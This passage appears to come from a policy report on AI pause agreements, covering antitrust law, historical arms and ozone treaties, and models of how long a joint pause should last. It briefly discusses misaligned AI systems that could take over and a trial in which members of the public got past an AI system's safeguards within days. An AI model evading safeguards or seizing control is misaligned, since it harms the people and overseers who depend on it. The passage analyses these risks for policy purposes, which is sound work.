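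Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, instead criticizes Alexander's fallback. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) argues that a plan in which the good companies accelerate to stay ahead of the bad ones amounts in practice to racing. The objection is relevant to conditional pledges in general, because a company that promises to stop if others do, but meanwhile develops AI as fast as it can, looks the same to its rivals as one that has promised nothing. Mowshowitz, who supports calls to stop, thinks the two camps differ less in practice than they appear to, since both want a global pause and moderate unilateral action might help either plan.

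### The antitrust problem

American competition law treats the two approaches differently. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

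Felstead shows how the legal risk varies with the design, using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and the others would stop work on similar models until they had met agreed safety standards. If each laboratory decides for itself, under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause risks outright condemnation. A middle option is for each laboratory to sign separately with a shared auditor that runs the tests and calls the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still cut another company's output.

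The same features that would make a pledge credible therefore create the legal exposure. A firm commitment, a duty to notify, verification and a penalty for leaving are all evidence of an agreement. By this logic, the deposit described above would make restraint more durable but would also strengthen the legal case against the pledge's members.

The companies also could not count on safety as a legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation before such a ruling,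 and the risk of triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

This gives Irving's approach a practical advantage. Anthropic could delay its own training run without asking a lawyer about the Sherman Act, but it would need considerable legal advice to exchange conditional promises with OpenAI. This legal difference also pushes companies towards acts they define alone, which are the hardest for rivals to interpret and match.

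Governments can remove the antitrust obstacle. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and they could use new guidance to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely one soon. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, compliance would not be a conspiracy. In his September plan, Amodei also accepts that some forms of coordination need government support. The Scher draft and Plan A would largely avoid the problem, because under both, governments make the agreement and then bind their own companies.

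## Treaties of abstention that held and that failed

If governments make the agreement, it will probably be a treaty. Most treaties also have a trigger, since they bind nobody until a set number of states, or certain named ones, have ratified them (formally accepted them after signing). If restraint worked like the footbridge, getting those ratifications would be the hard part and lasting restraint would follow. The table sorts four past cases of what Barrett calls mutual restraint.

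| | Restraint largely held | A major power broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold met | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Biological Weapons Convention |
| No threshold met | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 |

### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. It met that threshold and took effect on 1 January 1989. At first it required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later revisions required them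 to stop by 1996 and developing countries to stop by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out almost 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

The Montreal Protocol bars members from trading in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that cutting emissions remained a prisoner's dilemma, but this rule made joining more like an assurance game, in which a country wants to be a member if enough others are.

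Suppose a country saves 10 by staying outside a treaty and would lose 24 if the whole world refused to trade with it. If only the treaty's members refuse, and they make up a quarter of the market, the country loses 6 and stays out. If they make up two-thirds, it would lose 16, so it joins. A participation threshold can therefore help restraint last when it brings in enough of the market that outsiders would lose more from a trade ban than they save by staying out.

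Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so threats to impose them are hard to believe. Barrett explains that members had their own reason to carry out this one, because it kept factories outside the protocol from expanding to replace the production that members cut. The protocol also allows members to ban goods made with the chemicals, but they never had to use that power.

Barrett also concludes that a penalty large enough to deter countries from staying out of a treaty is large enough to deter members from breaking its rules, because a member can gain no more by breaking them than it would by staying out. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and the trade threat worked.

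Wealthy members brought in poorer countries by covering their compliance costs, which also made it fairer to threaten the poorer countries with sanctions. But in Barrett's account, this shifted the enforcement problem to the wealthy countries, because somebody then had to make sure they kept paying.

Restraint under the Montreal Protocol was much easier because chemical companies found substitutes for most uses of CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and companies that sold the substitutes gained from the ban. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits worth more than 100 times the cost, mostly by preventing skin cancer, and that the country would benefit even if it cut CFCs alone. The United States therefore had little temptation to keep producing CFCs while other countries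 cut back.

Anyone with the right instruments can also detect a large breach, because CFCs spread throughout the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. Other researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The breach went undiscovered for about six years, but the ozone layer could tolerate the delay because the damage depends on the total released over decades.

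### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It opened for signature in April 1972 and needed 22 ratifications to take effect, including by the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It met this requirement in March 1975, and almost every state now belongs.

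By then the Soviet Union had founded Biopreparat, a network of institutes that did weapons research under cover of civilian biotechnology. Together with military laboratories, it came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. The Soviet government thus helped to meet the threshold while expanding the work the treaty banned.

The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The laboratories, fermenters and skills used for biological weapons can also serve vaccine research, so even a visitor might have struggled to tell what they were being used for. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and independent scientists established the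 true cause only in the 1990s. The outside world got its first detailed account of Biopreparat in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty entered into force.

The Soviet Union's gain is less clear. It had weapons that its rivals had given up, but it could not use them to deter anyone without revealing them, and it already had nuclear weapons. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was any treaty, partly because it saw little use for them alongside its nuclear arsenal. American restraint therefore didn't depend on Soviet restraint, and it survived years of suspicion. But this also meant that the United States could not credibly threaten to resume its program. The Soviet Union had little reason to expect others to respond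 to a breach by racing, as members do in the earlier monthly condition.

Barrett argues that a penalty for staying out of a treaty also deters members from breaking it. That argument fails here because the convention had no such penalty, and because the penalty would deter breaches only if members could detect them. By keeping its programme secret, the Soviet Union could gain whatever goodwill came from joining and still keep its weapons.

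Mistrust also played a part. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed America's renunciation. If Soviet leaders shared that disbelief, they may have thought they were in a race that the United States had already left. The 22 ratifications could not correct that mistake, though inspections might have.

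### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and fear of the fallout spread around the world. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how the three came to stop. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. On 22 August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two did the same. All three carried out more tests before negotiations for a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

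Eisenhower's offer to suspend nuclear tests was a conditional pledge, but the moratorium was not a treaty. It had no entry threshold, agreed inspections or settled end date. France never joined and tested its first bomb in 1960.

The moratorium lasted 34 months. During that time the negotiators argued mainly about underground tests, which could look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets at first demanded a veto over visits. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state from 1959, would have accepted an imperfect verification system, since a fair chance of discovery might be enough to deter cheating. Conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on one that would catch every violation. Meanwhile the armed forces of both countries pressed to resume testing.

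On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began two days later. It tested more than 40 weapons in two months, according to *Presidential Speech* (Footage Farm, 1962), a transcript of a televised address by President Kennedy. The Soviet Union had been preparing in secret for many months while its diplomats negotiated. The moratorium banned only explosions, so these preparations did not violate it.

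American intelligence analysts examined the Soviet motives for resuming tests a week after the first explosion, in a secret assessment published as the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). They thought Soviet scientists needed tests for several kinds of weapon, most urgently for missile defences. They also thought Moscow had expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. When the Americans did not resume, and the West stood firm in the Berlin crisis, the Soviet leadership decided to go ahead, probably in late July.

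The technical gains were real but slow to take effect. Kennedy spoke of "some substantial gains in weaponry", while the intelligence analysts thought it very unlikely that new designs could become working weapons within the next few months. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet bomb designer, was the only person to object openly when Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced the decision at a Kremlin meeting. Sakharov argued that new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security.

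But part of the gain came from other countries seeing the breach. The American analysts believed that Khrushchev wanted to frighten neutral and Western countries into pressing Washington for concessions over Berlin. Better monitoring can't deter this kind of breach, because the state wants everybody to know about it. In the monthly condition, the gain from a breakout lasts only until the others respond, but intimidation can work on the day of the announcement.

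The table gives the American response.

| Date | Event | Time since the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1961 | Soviet testing begins | – |
| 5 September 1961 | Kennedy orders underground tests | 4 days |
| 15 September 1961 | The first American underground test | 2 weeks |
| 2 November 1961 | Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 2 months |
| Late April 1962 | American atmospheric tests begin | Almost 8 months |

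The United States could resume testing quickly, but not on the Soviet scale. By the time it resumed atmospheric tests, the Soviet series had been over for more than five months. Kennedy concluded in his address that a country which refrains from testing "obviously cannot match the gains of a nation conducting tests".

Breaking the moratorium damaged the Soviet Union's reputation. The State Department's *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27* (1962) reports that criticism of the new American tests was milder than expected, partly because Moscow had resumed testing first. In January 1963, Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* ruled out another indefinite moratorium.

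The three powers signed a more limited treaty that August. Burr and Montford show how close they had come to a full ban. Kennedy was willing to settle for five or six inspections a year, while Khrushchev would accept two or three. Neither compromised further, so the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground, where the powers couldn't agree how to check for them. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on condition that the country expanded its monitoring and kept its own testing programme going. Both conditions addressed the problem of 1961, when the Soviet Union was ready to test on a large scale and the United States was not.

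### A test ban that never took effect

Tests continued underground for almost thirty years. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. All five had carried out their last acknowledged tests before the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors when negotiators drew up the list. India objected to this rule from the beginning, and *History of the Treaty*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, records that India considered it unprecedented.

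The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was still not in force in autumn 2026. *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the treaty's own organisation, the CTBTO, reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July. Of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect, 35 have done so. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the other nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

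The American Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Ratification is thus a contribution that a state can withdraw, lowering the count even before the group reaches the threshold.

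In the footbridge example, each resident pays because the bridge won't be built otherwise. Each of the nine states is also legally pivotal, since the treaty cannot enter into force without it, but this has not persuaded them to ratify in thirty years. The likely reason is that testing has nearly stopped anyway, so they already have most of the benefit and lose little by not ratifying. Unanimity is also hard to reach, as with the seven laboratories in the proposed walkout. Even if each of the 44 states had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, there would be only about a 10 percent chance that all of them would ratify.

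The near-halt has two main exceptions. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998 and have not tested since, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty. Tests are worth far more to countries still learning to build bombs than to countries that have already conducted hundreds.

The older nuclear powers can maintain their weapons with computer simulations and data from past explosions. The United States has the most data because it carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that specialists agree that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Restraint therefore preserves the American advantage, which gives the United States a selfish reason to continue it.

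The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) already operates, although the treaty has not entered into force. Its stations detect vibrations in the ground, the sea and the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, describes the network as more effective than the treaty's negotiators expected. But it may miss very small explosions or be unable to distinguish them from other events. The treaty allows short-notice inspections to settle such doubts, but only once it is in force.

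Missing the threshold for entry into force has done some damage. In early 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. Data from the treaty's network and other seismic stations are inconclusive. If the treaty had been in force, members could have asked to inspect the site. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that President Trump has instead threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia, both of which deny testing.

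No state was openly violating the ban in October 2026, according to Kimball. In mid-November Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, warned that a return to testing could set off a domino effect, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported. The monitoring network also has financial problems. Restraint has held for a long time, but while the threshold remains unmet, the judgement of a few governments may be all that prevents an ambiguous tremor from leading to a new round of tests.

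### What the thresholds did

A threshold starts legal obligations, and it shows how widely a ban is supported. The reasons to keep abstaining mostly came from somewhere else.

| Case | What the threshold did | What sustained or ended restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Started duties in 1989, with most of the market inside | Trade bans, payments, substitutes and measurements of the air |
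| Biological Weapons Convention | Started duties in 1975 for both superpowers | Most states saw little use in the weapons, but nothing stopped one that did |
| Moratorium of 1958 to 1961 | There was none | Fear of being blamed for resuming, until military demands and Berlin outweighed it |
| Comprehensive test ban | Unmet, so no inspections on site | Low value of new tests to experienced powers, and good detection of all but the smallest |

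Both nuclear cases concern testing, and neither had a threshold that states had met. Yet one lasted 34 months and the other has lasted about thirty years among the five older nuclear powers, so a met threshold cannot explain the difference. The value of testing may explain it better, since in 1961 both sides were still developing new kinds of weapon, whereas by 1996 they had decades of data.

The Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention both met their thresholds but had very different results. A country that broke the protocol risked losing trade, and its chemicals could show up in air samples from other continents. The convention specified no penalty for violations and provided for no inspections. The Montreal threshold also suited its purpose better, because it counted consumption as well as countries. The convention needed 22 ratifications, including those of the three main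 powers, but the other 19 could come from any states, whether or not they had ever been able to make biological weapons.

In several cases restraint came before the treaty. The United States gave up biological weapons three years before the convention opened for signature, and the five older nuclear powers had stopped testing by the time they signed the test ban. States that ratify may often be formalizing a decision they had already made for their own reasons.

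### How much four cases can show

The four cases show that meeting a threshold is neither sufficient nor necessary for lasting restraint, since restraint failed in one case where the threshold was met and lasted in another where it wasn't. They can't show how much a threshold helps, because choosing one case for each cell of the table rules out any correlation between meeting the threshold and lasting restraint.

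Suppose that 50 of 100 hypothetical agreements met their thresholds. If restraint lasted in 45 of those 50 and in 5 of the other 50, meeting a threshold would predict lasting restraint very well. If it lasted in 25 of each group, meeting a threshold would not predict it at all. Both cases include agreements that met their thresholds and held, and agreements that missed them and failed, so one example of each cannot show whether thresholds predict restraint.

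Even a full count of treaties would be hard to interpret. Barrett notes that states comply with nearly all of their treaties, and that one explanation is that they sign only what they would have been happy to do anyway. An easy treaty would then meet its threshold and keep its members, but meeting the threshold would not be what kept them. Negotiators also choose the threshold. The test ban could have entered into force long ago if it had needed only a set number of ratifications from any states, but it would have done so without the United States or China.

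The Soviet Union was responsible for both failures, which began during the Cold War, while the two successes date mostly from the last years of the Cold War and afterwards. The character of that government or period could account for part of the contrast. It is also debatable which cases count as successes and which as failures, since North Korea broke the norm against testing and illegal factories broke the ban on CFCs, while most members of the Biological Weapons Convention appear to have kept it.

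These cases tell us more about how treaties of abstention hold or fail than about how often they do. We can trace how the threat of lost trade changed Russia's plans, or how secret preparation gave the Soviet Union a head start. Those accounts are still useful for AI where the same mechanism would operate.

### Where AI is different

AI development is harder to detect than nuclear testing but easier to detect than biological weapons work. Outsiders can find a large data centre, as they can a nuclear test site. Research on algorithms is easier to hide because, like the work at Biopreparat, it needs little special equipment and has innocent uses. A treaty covering both would probably restrain large data centres about as well as a test ban restrains nuclear testing, but restrain algorithm research only as well as the Biological Weapons Convention has restrained weapons work, unless whistleblowers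 came forward much sooner than Pasechnik did.

The 1961 breakout also suggests that inspectors should watch for preparation. An agreement that banned only the training run would repeat the moratorium's weakness, because a developer could comply while it stockpiled chips, assembled data and wrote the code for the run. The Scher draft covers some of this preparation through its chip registers and its limits on research.

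The commercial value of AI makes abstention more expensive than in any of the four cases. There was no market for nuclear tests and no legal market for biological weapons. CFCs had a market, but manufacturers could sell substitutes to the same customers. A more capable general-purpose AI has no obvious substitute. Existing models and specialised systems could meet part of the demand, and both the Scher draft and Plan A allow them. If they met most of it, companies might tolerate a ban, as DuPont did, but a company whose plans depend on much stronger models would not.

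A ban on selling AI chips to countries outside a treaty would be fairly similar to the Montreal trade ban. Few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so the governments that control those companies could make exclusion a serious penalty without first enrolling two-thirds of the market. But the penalty would weaken as excluded countries learned to make their own chips, and it would do little to a country that already had enough of them.

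The most serious difference between these treaties and an AI pause is speed. The ozone layer could absorb six years of illegal emissions, and the Soviet biological programme ran for some seventeen years under the convention without bringing a decisive victory. When the testing moratorium collapsed in 1961, the United States needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests, but this delay was tolerable because new warheads take a long time to reach the armed forces. In Gan's example of an AI pause, the time available to respond eventually becomes shorter than that. The same governments were also able to sign a partial test ban two years after the moratorium collapsed and a complete one in 1996, whereas a successful breakout to superintelligence might not leave a second chance.

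## Restraint for a limited time

The Montreal Protocol and the test bans commit their members to abstain permanently, but a pause in AI development might need to last only until developers know how to build advanced AI safely. Each month of restraint would add to a stock of safety knowledge, like an instalment on the footbridge. Once the stock was large enough, members could end the pause and keep the knowledge. This is the best case for applying the provision-point model to AI. The model assumes that members can't take back their contributions and that the good lasts. Restraint otherwise breaks both assumptions, but here members couldn't take back knowledge they had published, and the good might last.

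### What a month of pausing adds

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the hazard (the chance of catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet) depends on how capable AI is, how fast it is improving and how much its developers know about safety. The model multiplies the hazard by *e*⁻ˢ, where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A developer at full speed devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety. A year of this adds 1.03 to *S*, which reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

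A paused developer can learn faster by moving the half of its computing power that it used for capability research to safety research, which then has eleven times as much. Safety research goes only about 2.2 times as fast by Gan's formula, because returns diminish, but a year of it multiplies the later hazard by about 0.11.

The table gives the chance of a catastrophe if two rival countries both pause, continue their safety research and then resume development.

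| Length of the joint pause | Chance of catastrophe | Percentage points removed by the last year |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80% | – |
| 12 months | 27% | 53 |
| 24 months | 6.7% | 20 |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| 48 months | 1.5% | 0.8 |

These figures contain nothing like a provision point. A fund with a third of the footbridge's cost provides no bridge, but the first year of a three-year pause brings more than two-thirds of its benefit. Suppose a planned 36-month pause has a one in four chance of ending openly after 12 months, a one in four chance of ending openly after 24, and otherwise runs its full length. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 10 percent. If a pause shorter than 36 months achieved nothing, it would be 41 percent. The fear of contributing for nothing is therefore much weaker here than in the footbridge example, where a refund has to remove it.

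Gradual benefits also weaken the reason to continue. Suppose a country loses 1 unit of value for each month it pauses, and values avoiding a catastrophe at 100 units. In the first year, each month of joint pausing removes 4.4 percentage points of risk on average, which is worth 4.4 units to that country. In the third year, a month removes less than 0.4 points, so the country would rather stop after about two years. A country that values avoiding a catastrophe at 1,000 units would want to continue for about three. Since the pause needs both countries, it ends after about two years, when the less worried one wants to stop.

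### When the stock grows slowly

Abstention only makes time for the research that fills the stock. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe in a race is 80 percent. A leader that pauses alone for 12 months lowers it to 29 percent if it moves its research computing power to safety, but only to 71 percent if it uses all its computing power to serve customers. Inspectors who confirmed only that nobody was training new models would miss most of this difference.

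A pause also does less if AI would advance more slowly after it. The main figures are based on the assumption that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If it takes 36 months, a race ends in catastrophe 87 percent of the time, and a joint 24-month pause still leaves a 26 percent risk. A 36-month pause leaves a 10 percent risk, nearly all of it from the follower, whose safety research is slower. If the follower's safety research matched the leader's, the risk would drop to 1.5 percent.

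The smooth decline in risk depends on the assumption that every bit of safety knowledge reduces the danger by the same proportion. But according to Scher and colleagues, alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) can proceed by trial and error only while AI systems are too weak to take over. Researchers then get one chance to find out whether their methods still work on systems that could take over. On this view, an almost complete solution may be worth little, which would make safety knowledge a threshold good after all, with an unknown provision point.

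Even then, extra months would raise the chance of success gradually. If a solution were equally likely to arrive in any month of the next ten years, each month of pausing would add about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of having it. A three-year pause would then have a 30 percent chance of being long enough, which is far less reassuring than the table. Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work for a sufficiently cautious developer, but call it an irresponsible gamble because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or be misaligned themselves.

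The LessWrong post *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause can leave the world worse off than no pause. Such a pause may use up political will and the leader's advantage while the stock of chips grows, making later progress faster and more dangerous. According to the post, a simple slowdown is still probably better than nothing.

Those chips could have a large effect. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so an advance that would have taken the leader 18 months takes 6.5 months after a two-year pause and 3.6 months after a three-year one. The model includes a risk for each month that a capable system is in use and another for each step up in capability. A faster advance reduces the number of risky months without adding steps, so its only drawback in the model is that developers have less time to learn along the way. If speed is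 dangerous in itself, perhaps because governments couldn't keep up, a long pause would achieve less than the table shows.

### After the leader finishes

The low figures also depend on the assumption that the first country to arrive ends the danger for both, for example by using its AI to protect everyone. If the second country instead completes its own advance, the risk in Gan's model is 79 percent after a 24-month joint pause and 99 percent in a race.

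Safety knowledge reduces the danger from later developers only if they have it and use it, whereas a finished footbridge serves late arrivals as well as the people who paid for it. In another of Gan's simulations, the leader alone pauses for as long as it can without being overtaken, and the follower later finishes its own advance. The risk is 94 percent if the follower does safety research at half the leader's ordinary rate, and 62 percent if it matches that rate. If it works at half the rate but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47 percent. A country therefore has good reason to share its safety research with rivals, and an agreement could require this. Without such sharing, members could pause until they knew how to build AI safely and still be in danger from a developer that doesn't know how.

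### A known last month

In theory, cooperation for a limited time can unravel from its end. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each month of joint restraint is worth 3, a breakout 10, a joint race 0 and abstaining alone −2. If everyone knows that the pause ends after month 36, both members race in that month because they have no future cooperation left to lose. They can foresee this in month 35, and since restraint then can't earn them restraint in month 36, they race in month 35 too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

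Restraint unravels only if members are tempted to defect in the last month. If a breakout is worth 1 a month instead of 10, abstaining is still an equilibrium in that month, so restraint doesn't unravel. Unraveling also requires a known end date, and the students' token game avoided having one by rolling a die after each period. A pause with a one in 36 chance of ending each month would last 36 months on average, but members would never know that they were in the last month. This uncertainty would have the same effect as making members more impatient. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would reduce the longest response time at which restraint holds from six months to four.

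Restraint can also last until a known end date if something valuable follows it. A member gains 7 by cheating in month 36. But it would not cheat if the others could discover the breach in time to exclude it from a later arrangement worth more than about 7.4, such as a share in a joint AI project.

The monthly payoffs reward a breakout immediately, so they may overstate the temptation to break out in the last month. A secret project may gain nothing unless it overtakes the leader before the leader resumes. In Gan's main example, a follower that breaks out in month 31.8 of a 36-month pause needs the remaining 4.2 months to catch up. If it starts later, the leader will resume before the follower can overtake it. A breakout is then least likely to succeed in the final months, where backward induction starts.

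By the same reasoning, a 12-month pause would need no monitoring to stop this follower from overtaking, because the follower would need 12 months to catch up even if it cheated from the first day. The members could then agree on a second pause, but it could safely last only 8.6 months because computing power would have grown in the meantime. Before the second pause began, inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had started a secret project during the first. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, even the first pause could safely last only 4.4 months.

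An early restart doesn't remove every reason to cheat. A follower that can't overtake the leader can still narrow the gap and begin the next race in a better position. The leader might also cheat, and the time it would need to gain a decisive advantage is an assumption in Gan's model.

### How to decide that a pause is over

Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed agreements on weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its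 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

Finke considers an agreement that limits the computing power used in training and allows members to raise the limit in steps. The table gives Finke's ratings of some possible conditions for raising it.

| Condition | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects states' sovereignty |
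|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced | High | Medium | Medium |

The last condition comes closest to measuring whether the stock is large enough, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes one trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours looking for ways around an AI system's safeguards. No tester got harmful answers in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Under a treaty that relied on the first result, the safeguards would have counted as adequate too early. Companies that profit from AI would also have a strong incentive to pass the treaty's test, whether or not their systems were safe.

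Finke therefore recommends starting with a fixed term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

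Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. A longer notice period would better protect the remaining members against one that leaves openly, but it might tempt a member that feels threatened to cheat instead of waiting. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

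If an agreement has a fixed term, developers that expect it to lapse can spend the last months preparing to resume at full speed, as the Soviet Union prepared its nuclear tests during the moratorium. Members may have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The expiry date also gives companies and other interested groups an occasion to lobby against renewal.

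### What happens if nobody agrees

The two proposals described at the start end in different ways from Finke's and from each other.

| | Finke's recommendation | Scher draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned length | Five years, with an optional two more | Unlimited | Superintelligence delayed until 2040 |
| What allows development to resume | Conditions that members accept later | Consensus of the executive council | A restart planned for 2040 |

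The articles of the Scher draft contain no test for ending the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, including a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success and a globally monitored AI project. A conference would review the agreement every three years, but only the council could amend it. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could each keep the limits in place without the other's support. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but the others could still act against it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

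Plan A has a target date because its authors doubt that any treaty can last. *A short summary of AI 2040*, a post on the scenario, quotes their reasoning that the START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after thirty years, and that if Plan A did the same, the race would begin again. They would rather have superintelligence arrive earlier under good conditions than later in a chaotic race. One of them, Thomas Larsen, describes the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

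80,000 Hours describes the delay as a way to gain time to solve alignment. If solving it took longer than expected, a restart in 2040 could come too early. The AI Futures Project also offers a much longer halt, Plan S, as an alternative that might be even better.

Plan A's main pause would run from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's table, extra years stop making much difference well before a pause gets that long. But the table's figures don't apply directly to Plan A, because its pause would begin when AI is at about the level of the best human experts, while Gan's begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. More capable systems would be in use throughout Plan A's pause, which makes waiting more dangerous.

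### Whether a pause would become permanent

Some people fear that a temporary pause would never end. In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed expiry date. He expects governments to extend a pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Unused computing power would also build up during a long pause. Ending the pause could then cause a sudden jump in capabilities, so governments might keep extending it.

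The historical evidence is mixed. Barnett's essay lists several pauses that scientists or governments soon lifted, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous. It counts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium among those that became indefinite bans. But the Soviet Union broke that moratorium in 1961, and the treaty that followed still allowed underground tests. Human cloning, another of Barnett's examples, has never had a market comparable to AI's. German nuclear power did have a market, but other power stations could supply the same customers.

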